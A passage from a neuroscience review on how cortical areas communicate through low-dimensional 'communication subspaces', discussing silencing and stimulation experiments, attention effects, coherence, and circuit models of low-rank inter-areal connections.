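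DLAG favoured the correct direction, from premotor to primary motor cortex. Among shared latents with delays of up to 60 milliseconds, premotor cortex led by a median of 16 milliseconds, though primary motor cortex led in some. Canonical correlation did not reveal a direction, because the two areas' average activity aligned almost equally well at every shift from −30 to 30 milliseconds. Three measures of how well one neuron's firing helps to predict another's also failed to detect the premotor lead. One of them, Granger causality, slightly favoured the wrong direction, with prediction improving for 69% of pairs whose source neuron was in primary motor cortex and 60% of pairs whose source neuron was in premotor cortex.

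Saiki-Ishikawa and colleagues also trained simulated networks to reproduce the recordings and the silencing effects. The networks matched the asymmetry without sending more input from premotor to motor cortex than in the reverse direction. Instead, the simulated premotor area was better at sustaining its activity when its input disappeared. How strongly one area depends on another is therefore not the same as how much input it receives, and prediction from recordings may track neither. None of these three measures is reduced-rank regression, but that method is no less vulnerable to the problem.

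### What silencing V1 shows

Javadzadeh and Hofer silenced either V1 or LM in mice while recording from the other area at a matched position in the visual field. LM is a visual area that many researchers regard as the mouse counterpart of V2. The mice were discriminating between two gratings, each visible for half a second. Light activated inhibitory neurons in the silenced area for 150 milliseconds, starting at one of eight times, and cut the area's firing by more than 90%.

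Silencing V1 reduced firing in LM by a median of 33%, and about 55% of LM neurons changed significantly in at least one of the eight windows. Silencing LM shifted the median V1 neuron by only 4%, although 47% of V1 neurons changed. Some of those neurons fired more and others less, so an average over the population would have hidden the influence. These results show that the two areas affect each other, which no analysis of correlations could establish.

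To describe how silencing affected the population, Javadzadeh and Hofer found the direction in the target area's activity space that best separated silenced trials from normal ones. This direction rotated with a time constant of about 120 milliseconds, or about 15 milliseconds for feedback when the grating signalled a reward. The target's average activity pattern changed much more slowly. The direction also rotated more slowly in simulated data where silencing had the same effect at all times, so neither noise nor the changing response explains the rotation in the real data.

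The communication direction found by silencing a source area differs from the communication subspace in V1. It lies in the target area and describes what the target's activity loses when the source is silenced. The method returns a single direction for each window by construction, so it can't be used to count dimensions. Silencing also removes the source's predictive and private activity together, and pushes the source far outside its normal range. The experiment therefore shows that the source influences the target, but not which source activity patterns carry that influence.

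One cortical area may also influence another indirectly, through the thalamus. *Visual intracortical and transthalamic pathways carry distinct information to cortical areas* examined inputs to another mouse visual area, AL, from a visual nucleus of the thalamus. Silencing V1 suppressed about 62% of the thalamic nerve endings in AL in the median session. An area can therefore lose part of its thalamic input along with its direct input from V1, and a recording in the cortex would show only the combined effect.

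### Labelled projection neurons

If the shared activity travels along direct connections, neurons that project to an area should predict that area's activity better than their neighbours do. *Dissecting the contribution of corticocortical projections to shared cortical variability* (Oude Lohuis, 2026) is a conference abstract that reports a test of this. The experimenters used a virus to label V1 neurons that project to PM, a higher visual area in mice, and PM neurons that project back to V1, then imaged labelled and unlabelled neurons together.

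Labelled neurons accounted for more of the activity in their own target area, in both directions. But most of the activity that the areas shared was related to the animal's behaviour. Removing that component weakened the predictions overall but made the advantage of the labelled neurons clearer. This is the most direct evidence so far on the brain-wide explanation, and it partly supports it. In awake mice, a subspace fitted to raw activity largely captures behavioural state, but a smaller component follows the wiring. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much smaller that component is.

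The same shared signals also appeared, more weakly, in the unlabelled neurons, as we would expect if neighbouring cells exchange signals or share inputs. A neuron can therefore contribute to a predictive dimension without sending anything to the target. The labelled V1 neurons were most strongly correlated with the PM neurons that project back to V1. This loop makes it hard to assign the shared activity to one direction, even when the experimenter knows where each cell projects.

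### Stimulating chosen patterns

An experiment could test a private dimension by creating activity along it and checking whether the target area responds. Holographic stimulation comes close to making this possible. It uses shaped laser light to activate chosen neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein, while a microscope images many others. *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex* used it on clusters of 6 to 14 targets while imaging V1 and LM together, to map how the effect of feedback depends on position in the visual field.

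Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, built an instrument that can do this while imaging several areas of the mouse cortex. They activated different groups of 3 to 20 neurons in LM and trained a decoder to identify the group from activity elsewhere. The decoder was right on 65% of trials using only neurons outside LM, compared with 50% by chance. So other areas respond differently to different LM patterns, even when the patterns involve few cells. But they didn't choose the groups to lie along predictive or private dimensions, so the result doesn't show whether other areas respond to private activity.

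A decisive experiment would first fit the map from source to target activity using ordinary recordings, then stimulate the source area along dimensions inside and outside the communication subspace. The changes in activity would be the same size in both cases and stay within the source's natural range.

| Target responds to predictive pattern | Target responds to private pattern | Likely meaning |
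|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The target reads the predictive dimension and not the private one |
| yes | yes | The target reads more than the correlations revealed |
| no | yes | The regression picked out the wrong dimensions |
| no | no | The prediction came from common input or reverse flow, or the stimulation was too weak |

A private direction such as (1, −1) requires one neuron to fire more and another to fire less, but this kind of stimulation only excites. The experimenter could instead compare the effects of exciting each neuron alone. These two patterns differ by (1, −1), so a target insensitive to that direction should respond identically to both, and a decoder like the one above should perform at chance. Chance performance would be weak evidence that the direction is private unless the same decoder could distinguish patterns that differ along a predictive dimension.

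Connections within the source can turn private activity into predictive activity within milliseconds, so experimenters would need to measure the target before that happens. The decoding experiment collected only 4.5 images per second, which is too slow. Experimenters would also have to verify how the stimulation affected source neurons it didn't target.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison for two cortical areas. The tools for it are most advanced in mice, but the evidence that a target area follows fewer dimensions of source activity than a matched group of source neurons comes from macaques. A mouse experiment would have to show the same difference before it could test what the private dimensions do.

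## How attention, task and context change what is communicated

Animals use the same sensory signal differently from one moment to the next. A monkey can watch two patches of moving stripes and respond only to changes in the one that a cue marks as relevant. Its visual cortex responds to both patches, and the brain is unlikely to rewire the connections between areas in the time the monkey takes to switch, so something faster must determine which signals reach the areas that plan the response. Semedo and colleagues suggested that communication subspaces could do this. If each target area is influenced by activity in a different subspace, the source area can change which target it affects by changing its pattern of activity.

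Suppose a source area has two neurons. Target A reads the first, with weights (1, 0), and target B reads the second, with weights (0, 1), so a signal along (0, 1) reaches only B. The brain could redirect the signal to A by moving it toward (1, 0) or by changing what A reads. The table also includes a change in gain, which is easy to mistake for either of these.

| What changes | Signal in the source | Weights of target A | Does a map fitted before the change still work? |
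|---|---|---|---|
| The source's activity | moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0) | stay at (1, 0) | yes |
| The subspace | stays along (0, 1) | go from (1, 0) to (0, 1) | no |
| The gain | stays along (1, 0) | go from (1, 0) to (2, 0) | right direction, wrong size |

An experimenter can therefore fit a map in one condition and test it in the other. This works only if the source fluctuates along both directions in both conditions. Otherwise, a connection that was already there can look new.

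### Different targets, overlapping subspaces

Routing of this kind requires targets to read at least partly different subspaces. Iyer and colleagues found distinct subspaces for different visual areas in the mouse recordings they analysed, but with a lot of overlap. MacDowell and colleagues report a similar arrangement on a larger scale in *Multiplexed subspaces route neural activity across brain-wide networks* (2025), where different dimensions of one region's activity were related to different but overlapping networks of regions. Young, Shin and colleagues (2025) cite this work in *Hippocampal–Prefrontal Communication Subspaces Align with Behavioral and Network Patterns* to support the idea that a population selects its targets by aligning its spiking with the appropriate subspace.

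*Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* measured the overlap by removing dimensions. The experimenters imaged eight cortical regions while mice remembered for four seconds whether a rod had touched their left or right whiskers. They removed the two dimensions of a source region's activity that best predicted one target region, and tested how well the remaining activity predicted other targets. Predictions of the other targets also got worse, so the targets shared predictive dimensions.

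The shared dimensions limit how selectively a source can address one region, but the study suggests that they make the system more robust, because a second route can carry a signal when the first fails. Mice with an Alzheimer's-related mutation performed about as well as controls in the basic task but made more errors when a distracting touch interrupted the delay. In these mice, activity in different target regions followed less similar patterns in the source, and the pattern relevant to any one target changed more from second to second. Predicting activity in another region also took more dimensions than in controls, but the number needed to predict activity within a region did not differ significantly.

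The lower similarity is hard to interpret because predictions were also less accurate in the mutant mice, and noisy estimates of two subspaces look less alike even when the true subspaces are the same. Noise is less likely to explain the extra dimensions, since it usually hides weak dimensions and lowers the count. The study links less overlap to poorer memory but does not show that one causes the other.

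Different subspaces can share neurons. *Subspace communication in the hippocampal-retrosplenial axis* (2026) examined the mouse hippocampus and one of its cortical targets, using a version of canonical correlation analysis that relates two regions while accounting for the influence of a third. The subspaces that linked one part of the hippocampus to its inputs and to its cortical target drew on overlapping groups of neurons, which recombined across experiences and brain states. During sleep after an experience, activity returned in several of these subspaces, but its return correlated with replay of the experience only in those linking the hippocampus to its inputs. The same population can therefore take part in two interactions that change in different ways.

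### What attention changes

Srinath, Ruff and Cohen (2021), in *Attention improves information flow between neuronal populations without changing the communication subspace*, compared communication between the same two areas with and without attention. They recorded from two monkeys, in the motion-sensitive visual area MT and in its target, the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure outside the cortex that helps to direct the eyes. Two patches of moving stripes flashed on and off, one inside the recorded neurons' receptive fields and one on the opposite side of the screen. In each block of about 100 trials, the monkey learned which patch was more likely to change direction, and it earned juice for looking at the patch that changed. The monkeys detected 76.5% of medium-difficulty changes at the more likely location and 51.8% at the other.

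The analysis used only the identical flashes before any change, so the images were the same in both conditions. The 15 sessions had on average 20 MT units, 23 collicular units and about 1,300 flashes per condition. Srinath and colleagues randomly split each population in half, fitted maps within and between the two structures, and averaged the results over 20 splits.

When attention was on the patch in the receptive fields, MT activity predicted collicular activity significantly better, and collicular activity predicted MT activity better. Predictions within each structure did not change significantly. The number of predictive dimensions hardly changed, either within or between structures.

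| Source and target | Dimensions, attention inside the receptive fields | Dimensions, attention elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| MT to colliculus | 1.8 | 1.75 |
| colliculus to MT | 1.6 | 1.55 |
| MT to MT | 3.67 | 3.74 |
| colliculus to colliculus | 4.0 | 3.9 |

As with V1 and V2, predicting activity in the target population took fewer dimensions than predicting activity in a matched group within the source population. It also took fewer dimensions than the target population's own shared fluctuations occupied.

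Attention could improve predictions from MT without strengthening MT's effect, by reducing the variance from other sources. Suppose MT contributes 1 unit of variance to a collicular neuron and everything else contributes 9, so MT explains 10% of the total. If attention reduces the rest to 6, MT explains 14%, although its contribution is the same. But a drop in independent noise should also have improved predictions within the colliculus. Predictions between random halves of the collicular neurons did not improve, although attention had a more pronounced effect when the experimenters separated visual from motor neurons. A drop in noise is therefore a less likely explanation, but still possible.

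Attention also improved predictions between two cortical areas, from V1 to MT, in a second data set with about 51 V1 neurons and one MT neuron in each of 32 sessions. A map to one neuron has a rank of at most 1, so these recordings cannot show whether the number of dimensions stayed the same.

The claim in the paper's title, that the communication subspace does not change, is based on the number of dimensions staying the same. Subspaces with the same number of dimensions can still point in different directions, so Srinath and colleagues also used the map from one attention condition to predict activity in the other. This made little difference to accuracy within a structure but reduced it between structures. The evidence therefore supports a stable number of dimensions but goes against a fixed linear map.

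A change in gain alone could also produce this loss. For example, a map that uses a weight of 1 when the correct weight is 2 loses a quarter of the explained variance, and one that uses 2 when the correct weight is 1 predicts no better than guessing the mean. Semedo avoided this problem when comparing gratings by keeping the subspace from one condition and refitting the weights within it. The same test with attention would show whether attention changes the relevant directions or only the strength of the signals along them.

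### When a fixed connection looks like a changing one

Srinath and colleagues suggest that the subspace may be fixed but nonlinear, so that attention moves activity to a different part of a curve. An example shows how this could work. Let x₁ and x₂ be the firing of two source neurons relative to some reference level, and suppose that the target's response is always

y = x₁ + x₂²/2

For small fluctuations, the weight on x₂ is the slope of x₂²/2, which equals the average value of x₂. If that average is 0, the best linear weights are (1, 0) and the second neuron appears private. If attention raises the average to 1, the weights become (1, 1). This rotates the predictive direction by 45 degrees without changing the rank, which is still 1, or any connection.

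This explanation is attractive because it allows attention to act quickly without altering synapses. It also makes the two mechanisms harder to tell apart, because the source's activity changes, as in the fixed account, but every linear analysis will show a new subspace.

Unrecorded neurons create a similar ambiguity. Suppose the target area receives input from an unrecorded neuron with a weight of 1 and no input from a recorded neighbour. If the two source neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, the regression gives the neighbour a weight of 0.6. If attention reduces their correlation to 0.2, the fitted weight drops to 0.2. Communication seems to have weakened by two thirds, although attention changed only the correlations within the source area. Attention often changes correlations within visual areas, so this problem could affect real recordings.

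Splitting trials into two conditions also works poorly when the relevant state varies continuously, like alertness. Celotto and colleagues developed a method for this case, which lets the map depend on a set of state variables z, such as running speed and pupil size:

W(z) = W + Σᵢ (cᵢ · z) bᵢaᵢᵀ

W is the average map. Each added term links a source pattern aᵢ to a target pattern bᵢ, with a strength that depends on a weighted sum of the state variables, cᵢ · z. For example, suppose two source neurons connect to one target neuron with average weights of (1, 0). A term with the source pattern (1, 0) changes the gain of the existing link. A term with the source pattern (0, 1) adds a link from the second source neuron, which is private in the average map but predictive in some states.

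To fit the model, the analyst first removes the activity in each population that the state variables linearly predict, because running could otherwise drive both populations and look like an interaction between them. The analyst then fits the average map, and finally fits the state-dependent terms to the activity that map leaves unexplained. Comparing each aᵢ and bᵢ with the average subspaces shows whether the state reshapes existing interactions, recruits private dimensions on one side, or links patterns that are private on both sides.

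Celotto and colleagues applied the method to mice viewing gratings or films. They imaged nerve fibres running from the prefrontal cortex into V1, together with a class of V1 inhibitory neurons. The state-dependent terms significantly improved predictions in 13 of 28 sessions, where they explained an average of 0.7% of the variance in the V1 neurons. Restricting the prefrontal patterns to the average source subspace significantly reduced this share, but restricting the V1 patterns to the average target subspace did not. Behavioural state therefore changed which prefrontal patterns predicted V1 activity, while the V1 patterns involved stayed much the same.

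This is more specific evidence for a changing source subspace than the attention study provides, but the effect is small and a fixed curve could still explain it. In the example above, suppose running raises the second neuron's firing by z, so that x₂ = z + u, where u is its remaining fluctuation. Then x₂²/2 contains the product zu, which is the kind of term the method is designed to detect. Removing the linear effect of running from the source activity eliminates z but not this product. Like any regression on simultaneous activity, the method also cannot show that the prefrontal fibres cause the change.

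### Learning and mistakes

If a source redirects signals by moving them into a communication subspace, practice might align task information more closely with that subspace. In *Coordinated multi-level adaptations across neocortical areas during task learning*, Han and Helmchen (2025) tested this in 15 mice that learned to choose between two water spouts based on the texture of sandpaper touching their whiskers. A tone before each texture indicated which one was coming. They imaged S1, the primary touch area, together with one of two parts of the parietal cortex, an association area that receives input from several senses. Briefly silencing either parietal part in trained mice made them perform worse.

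For each session, Han and Helmchen found the direction in activity space that best separated the average responses to the two textures, and did the same for tones and choices. They used canonical correlation analysis to find the direction most strongly shared between the areas. As the mice learned, the task directions in both parietal parts aligned more closely with the directions shared with S1. When trained mice made mistakes, this alignment was weaker in S1 and in one of the parietal parts, even though the strength and dimensionality of the interaction between areas hardly changed.

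The results on errors fit the idea that the source area sometimes fails to put the relevant signal into an intact channel. But the channel also changed with learning, which increased the number of significant shared dimensions between S1 and the parietal areas. Because Han and Helmchen did not track individual neurons across days, they could measure the angle between the task direction and the shared direction in each session, but could not tell which had turned towards the other.

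Alignment can also increase without any change in routing. If both areas learn to distinguish the textures more clearly, their activity will vary together more strongly from one texture to another. Canonical correlation analysis will detect this shared variation unless the analyst first removes the average response to each texture. Tracking the same neurons throughout training and comparing only their trial-to-trial fluctuations would address both problems.

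In people, evidence linking subspaces to behaviour is limited. Binish, Knight and Helfrich (2025), in *A Communication Subspace Relays Behaviorally-relevant Information from Human Prefrontal to Motor Cortex*, recorded from electrodes on the brain's surface in 12 patients with epilepsy, who responded faster when the context made a target predictable. The experimenters found no sign of this benefit when they analysed each area's signals separately, but prefrontal activity projected onto a low-dimensional subspace shared with the motor cortex correlated with behaviour (ρ = 0.79). If each patient contributed one data point, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.4 to 0.94. Each electrode also pools the activity of many neurons, so the dimensions are patterns across recording sites and can't be compared directly with those found in monkeys or mice.

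### Communication through coherence

An older proposal, communication through coherence, explains flexible routing by the timing of spikes. The activity of many neural populations rises and falls rhythmically, and their sensitivity to input changes over each cycle. According to *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination*, the hypothesis holds that input is most effective when it arrives during the sensitive part of the cycle. Two rhythms are coherent when they keep a consistent phase relation. If this relation brings the source's spikes to the target during its sensitive phase, they have a large effect, but otherwise many arrive when the target is less responsive.

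Suppose a target's sensitivity alternates between 1.5 and 0.5 during a cycle. Spikes that arrive at the peak have three times the effect of the same spikes at the trough, and spikes at random times have an average effect of 1. The brain can therefore strengthen or weaken communication by shifting the phase at which spikes arrive, without changing the number of spikes, the pattern across neurons or the strength of the synapses.

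The hypothesis offers a fast mechanism, and many experiments have found synchrony between areas that changes with behaviour. But *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* notes that definitive causal evidence is lacking and that communication could cause coherence, rather than the other way round. If a source area has a rhythm and its connections pass that rhythm on, the two areas will become coherent. Vinck, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *Principles of large-scale neural interactions*, treat this as one of four possible mechanisms, along with synchronization, resonance and nonlinear integration. They object to the original hypothesis partly because cell types and layers lock to a rhythm so differently and the dynamics vary so much between networks and states.

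The evidence for subspaces has a similar weakness, since it consists mostly of correlations between areas. Phase alignment and subspaces each better explain a different kind of selection. Phase alignment can favour one source over another when both send signals to the same target, but by itself it amplifies everything that arrives at the right time, including signals the target does not need. A subspace can separate two signals that leave the same source at the same moment. The brain might use both, with a rhythm setting the gain of a channel and the pattern of activity determining which signals enter it.

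Young and colleagues compared rhythms and subspaces directly in seven rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze. They recorded from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, focusing on the theta rhythm (6 to 12 cycles per second). When theta power, the strength of the rhythm, was high, hippocampal activity predicted prefrontal activity better and along fewer dimensions. The activity most strongly shared by the two regions was related to theta power (R = 0.25) but hardly at all to theta coherence (R = 0.03). As the rats learned, coherence declined, while the relation between shared activity and theta power grew stronger.

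These results are evidence against theta coherence as the main control on shared activity in this task, but weaker evidence against the general hypothesis. Coherence is harder to estimate than power over a short period because it depends on a phase relation that persists over several cycles, and estimation errors weaken correlations. Running speed was also related to the shared activity, so some of the link with theta power could reflect movement. Models that combined behaviour and theta power predicted the shared activity better than models using either alone, which suggests that movement isn't the whole explanation. The tests of dimensionality treated 50 random divisions of each rat's neurons as separate observations, so their p-values are too small for a sample of seven animals.

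*Ramping dynamics and theta oscillations reflect dissociable signatures during rule-guided human behavior*, a study of human prefrontal and motor cortex, interprets theta differently from the rat study. It proposes that patterns of prefrontal activity encode the current rule while theta synchrony transfers the action plan to the motor cortex. The two findings need not conflict, because the studies used different species, tasks and signals. *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain* describes the routing mechanism as not yet fully understood and notes that the main oscillation-based theories may be compatible.

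### Evidence that would separate the mechanisms

Most subspace analyses can't detect the timing that coherence depends on. Srinath and colleagues counted spikes over 200 milliseconds, which is eight cycles of a 40 Hz gamma rhythm, so their counts contain no information about phase. If attention aligned the rhythms of MT and the colliculus, their regression would show a stronger relation between the two areas with the same number of dimensions, which is what they found. They argue for the longer window because fluctuations over hundreds of milliseconds correlate with perceptual decisions, whereas very fast ones do not. That is a good reason to study slow fluctuations, but it doesn't show what strengthened the relation.

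Finding both signatures in one recording would not settle the question either, because attention increases gamma synchrony and improves reduced-rank predictions together in the network model of *Distributed and dynamical communication*. The number of dimensions in that model stays at about three. Silencing a source in different contexts can show that its influence depends on the task, but it removes both the source's rhythm and activity patterns.

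A better experiment would extend the stimulation test proposed earlier by delivering the predictive and private patterns at the sensitive and insensitive phases of the target's rhythm. If phase controls access to the target, both patterns should have more effect at the sensitive phase, but if the subspace controls access, the private pattern should have no effect at any phase. A private pattern that works only at the sensitive phase would suggest that the rhythm changes which dimensions affect the target. A predictive pattern that works at every phase, but better at the sensitive one, would suggest that the rhythm changes only the gain.

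Repeating the stimulation while the animal switches attention would also help to separate a fixed subspace from a changing one, because the experimenter chooses the source pattern. If the response to an identical pattern depends on attention, something has changed in the path to the target or in the target itself. If the response stays the same, attention must work mainly by changing the activity that the source produces. The experimenter would have to match the source's average activity across conditions to exclude the fixed-curve explanation, because the effect of the same added spikes can depend on that average.

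## Circuits that would produce low-dimensional communication

Nobody has mapped the connections between the V1 and V2 neurons in these recordings, so theorists build model circuits and check whether the same analysis gives a similar result. Suppose the target's fluctuations y equal Wx plus noise unrelated to the source's fluctuations x, where W now stands for the actual connections. The covariance between target and source is then WΣ, where Σ is the source's covariance matrix. The rank of WΣ can't exceed the rank of either W or Σ. For example, if two source neurons each drive their own target neuron, W has rank 2. But if the source neurons always rise and fall together, so do the target neurons, apart from the noise, and the regression returns rank 1.

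Real source neurons also fluctuate independently, which gives Σ full rank. But a V2 neuron may sum the activity of many V1 neurons, and the electrodes record only about a hundred of them. The independent fluctuations of the unrecorded inputs act as noise in the regression, so the recorded neurons can predict mainly the activity that V1 neurons share. This shared activity often has few detectable dimensions, so many kinds of wiring would give a low measured rank. A low measured rank therefore doesn't by itself show that the wiring is low-rank.

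It is harder to explain why predicting V2 took fewer dimensions of the V1 source's activity than predicting other V1 neurons did. The source's activity was the same for both targets, so it can't explain the difference on its own.

### Few projecting neurons

Only some of the neurons in V1's output layers project to V2, which might limit the number of dimensions of V1 activity that can affect V2. Semedo tested this by simulating 10,000 source neurons and 30 target neurons, each of which summed the source activity with random weights. In one version, only 500 source neurons projected to the targets, and the other 95% had a weight of zero for every target. In a second version, all 10,000 projected. Semedo rescaled the target activity so that its covariance matrix had the same eigenvalues in both versions, because simpler target activity would itself lower the rank of the regression. The regression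 used 100 randomly chosen source neurons and all 30 targets, and Semedo repeated the process 25 times with new weights and samples.

| Source neurons that project | Weights | True rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | random | 30 | 15.6 |
| all | random | 30 | 15.2 |
| 5% | combinations of 5 basic patterns | 5 | 4.6 |

The bottleneck made no significant difference. On average, only 5 of the 100 observed source neurons projected to the target, yet the estimated rank was three times that. A neuron that doesn't project can still predict the target's activity if it fluctuates with neurons that do, so the other 95 observed neurons carried information about the roughly 495 projecting neurons outside the sample. The estimates fell short of 30 because the sample was small and the data were finite.

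Low-rank weights also reproduced the finding that the source's dominant dimensions predict V2 less well than its predictive dimensions do. When the weights were built from five patterns, the communication subspace was randomly oriented relative to the dominant dimensions, so those dimensions predicted the target less well. When the weights were random, the dominant dimensions predicted the target nearly as well as the predictive dimensions did, with or without a bottleneck.

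Semedo concludes that a bottleneck can't explain the communication subspace and that only a low-dimensional map reproduced the findings. The first conclusion holds for bottlenecks as wide as the simulated one, in which 500 neurons projected to 30 targets, too many to limit the true rank to less than 30. With only two projecting neurons, the rank could not exceed 2. The second conclusion covers only the circuits that Semedo simulated, and the third version was designed to have low rank.

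Semedo also looked for a bottleneck in the regression weights from the real data. If only a few recorded neurons mattered, there should be a few large weights and many small ones. The weights instead varied broadly, with no sign of two groups. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because neurons that don't project can get large weights from unrecorded neighbours that do.

### Low-rank connections between areas

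A low-rank link could take two forms. In one, a small group of intermediary neurons, perhaps in the thalamus, receives input from the source area and projects to the target, so the rank can't exceed the number of intermediaries. In the other, the areas connect directly, but the connection strengths follow only a few patterns. In the simplest case, every connection has the same strength and sign, so the target responds only to the source's average activity. *Structure of activity in multiregion recurrent neural networks* (Clark and Beiran, 2025) describes both forms and analyses what happens when such links join several regions.

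In their model, the connection from neuron j in one region to neuron i in another has the strength

mᵢnⱼ/N

where N is the number of neurons per region. The pattern n determines what the link reads from the source, and the pattern m determines where the signal arrives in the target. Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, naturally produces products of this kind. Within each region, the connections combine a similar rank-one part with random strengths.

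Strong random connections within a region make its activity chaotic and high-dimensional. Hardly any of this activity reaches other regions, because a random pattern overlaps with n by only about 1/√N. With 10,000 neurons per region, that is about 1% of the overlap of a well-aligned pattern. A region can therefore have strong, high-dimensional activity while sending only a one-dimensional signal to other regions.

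Activity inside a region can also stop it from relaying signals. In the simplest version of the model, without random connections, a region takes part in two feedback loops, one within itself and one through other regions. Activity in a loop grows as long as the loop's strength times the neurons' gain is above 1, and the gain falls as activity increases because the neurons saturate. If the internal loop has strength 2 and the external loop 1.5, internal activity grows until the gain is ½. The external loop's strength times the gain is then 1.5 × ½ = 0.75, so its activity dies out and the region relays nothing. If we swap the two strengths, the internal activity dies out instead and the region relays signals. The gain and the overall level of activity are the same in both cases, so an experimenter couldn't tell from either one whether the region is relaying.

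Random connections interfere with relaying in a different way. As they get stronger, the signals between regions first weaken, then coexist with chaotic activity, and finally disappear. An outside input can switch a region from generating its own activity to relaying signals. In a simulation of five regions, Clark and Beiran gave such a region an input that the others could receive and feed back. The activity in its internal loop died down, and it began to relay.

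The model reproduces both rich activity within areas and a restricted link between them, but Clark and Beiran built the restriction in, citing the V1-V2 results as a reason. They note that low-rank connections are a simple explanation for those results but not the only one. When the model settles into a steady state, the signals between regions are constant apart from small deviations. It would need a varying input or its rhythmic regime, in which these signals rise and fall in cycles, to produce the trial-to-trial fluctuations that Semedo analysed.

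Clark and Beiran make new predictions about routing. They suggest estimating a region's communication subspace from spontaneous activity and then measuring how much of the region's task activity falls inside that subspace. If their account is right, this overlap should shrink when the region's internal activity becomes stronger, even if its neurons fire just as much.

### Unstable activity within an area

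A low measured rank does not require low-rank connections between areas. Gozel and Doiron, in *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, simulated a sender and a receiver network, each with 40,000 excitatory and 10,000 inhibitory spiking neurons on a grid. Neurons were more likely to connect to others nearby, and nothing forced the connections to have low rank. Signals between the networks ran only from sender to receiver. When they sampled 50 neurons from each network, the estimated rank was always far below 50.

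Gozel and Doiron then disturbed the balance between excitation and inhibition in one network at a time, by making inhibition reach further across the grid or act more slowly. This created waves and patches of activity that many neurons shared.

| Unstable network | Prediction of the receiver | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|
| receiver | worse | lower |
| sender | better | higher |

The connections between the networks were the same throughout, so the estimated rank can change even when the connections do not. Recordings from the receiver alone can be ambiguous, because wide-reaching inhibition in either network lowers the dimensionality of the receiver's activity. Comparing the two networks is more informative. The sender's activity predicted the receiver's best when their shared activity had a similar number of dimensions, but prediction was poor if the two networks had different kinds of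 patterns.

Prediction can fail because the receiver responds nonlinearly. To test for this, Gozel and Doiron drove one half of a network at 7 spikes per second and the other at 3, swapped the halves, and added the two responses. In a linear network, the sum would equal the response to a uniform input of 10 spikes per second. With wide-reaching inhibition, the sum differed from that response by 5.3 spikes per second for the average neuron. With slow inhibition, the difference was only 1.1, so this network was close to linear.

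Slow inhibition disrupts prediction by creating activity that doesn't depend on the sender. Gozel and Doiron replayed the same sender spikes to the receiver twice, changing only the starting voltages of the receiver's excitatory neurons. With slow inhibition, the large-scale pattern of activity differed between the two runs. With wide-reaching inhibition, the large-scale pattern repeated, even though individual spikes did not. In that network, the sender still controlled the receiver reliably, but a linear regression missed much of this control.

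These simulations show how a working connection can appear weak and low-dimensional. But they are a poor match for the V1-V2 recordings, because an unstable receiver should be hard to predict, and V2 was at least as predictable as the V1 target. The model also has no matched target group within the sender, so it doesn't address the difference between the V1 and V2 targets. Receiver instability is a more plausible concern in studies that compare areas or brain states where the strength of prediction also differs.

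Activity patterns can also make the subspace temporary. In Ni, Harris and Gong's two-area spiking model (*Distributed and dynamical communication*), connections again depend on distance. Localized bursts of activity wander across each area, and when two bursts reach corresponding places, they synchronize for about 30 milliseconds. During these episodes, three dimensions of activity in one area predict activity in the other about as well as a full regression does, but prediction is much weaker at other times.

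The model therefore produces a low-rank relation, although its design doesn't directly impose one. It also explains how which neurons are relevant could change within tens of milliseconds. Ni and colleagues found some support in recordings from nine mice. V1 was easier to predict from the neighbouring area LM during bursts in the theta rhythm, and three dimensions gave 91% of the best performance. But neither analysis compared this with prediction within an area, so this account also doesn't explain the main contrast.

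### Feedback and normalization

A theory that does produce the contrast comes from work on divisive normalization, in which a neuron's response depends on its own input relative to the input of its neighbours. In its basic form, with d for each neuron's input and σ² for a constant, the response is

d² / (σ² + sum of d² over all neurons)

If σ² is 10 and two neurons have inputs of 3 and 1, the first responds with 9/20 = 0.45. If the second neuron's input rises to 3, the first neuron's response falls to 9/28, or about 0.32, although its own input has not changed.

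*Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* (Pal, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which V1 and V2 both normalize their responses and excite each other. Each area has 72 principal neurons arranged in a ring by preferred orientation. Connections between the areas are strongest for neurons at matching positions on the two rings, and the feedback weights equal the feedforward weights. The model is nearly linear for small fluctuations, so Pal and colleagues could calculate the covariance between all the neurons and apply reduced-rank regression to it without simulating trials.

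In the model, the V1-V2 subspace had fewer dimensions than the V1-V1 subspace, as in the recordings. Pal and colleagues didn't fit the model to the recordings, and the result held over a wide range of parameters. They also didn't constrain the connections between the areas to be low-rank. They describe the connection matrix as diagonally dominant, and a strictly diagonally dominant matrix has full rank. The model is a counterexample to Semedo's suggestion that only a low-dimensional map can reproduce the difference in rank.

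The rank stayed low when Pal and colleagues removed normalization, so normalization is not what keeps it low. The rank rose when they connected every V1 neuron to every V2 neuron, or when they replaced a grating with an image that drives neurons across the whole ring. A likely reason for the low rank is that a grating mostly excites neurons with similar preferences, which connect mainly to their counterparts in the other area. If so, the 2.2 dimensions measured in V2 partly reflect the choice of stimulus.

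Normalization affects how communication varies with frequency. In the model, V1 predicts V2 best at the frequencies where the two areas are most coherent. These frequencies rise from about 20 Hz for a faint grating to about 40 Hz for a strong one. The subspace also has the fewest dimensions at those frequencies. Without normalization, these peaks disappear. Pal and colleagues conclude that coherence and communication subspaces are two results of the same circuit rather than competing mechanisms.

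In the model, stronger feedback from V2 improves prediction between the areas, worsens prediction within V1, and hardly changes the rank. This partly matches the attention experiment in MT and the superior colliculus, where prediction between the structures improved at a constant rank. However, prediction within each structure did not get significantly worse, although the theory suggests it should if attention acts through feedback. Increasing the gain of the feedforward input in the model instead weakens prediction both between and within areas. The model treats feedback as instantaneous, so it can't yet explain the delays that separate feedforward from feedback signals in the recordings.

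### Gain changes that gate the signal

The same connections can also pass on different signals in different contexts. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, by Barbosa and colleagues, examines this with recordings from rats that had to respond to either the pitch or the location of a sound, depending on the context. Neurons in the primary auditory cortex (A1) encoded both features, while neurons in the prefrontal cortex encoded only the relevant one.

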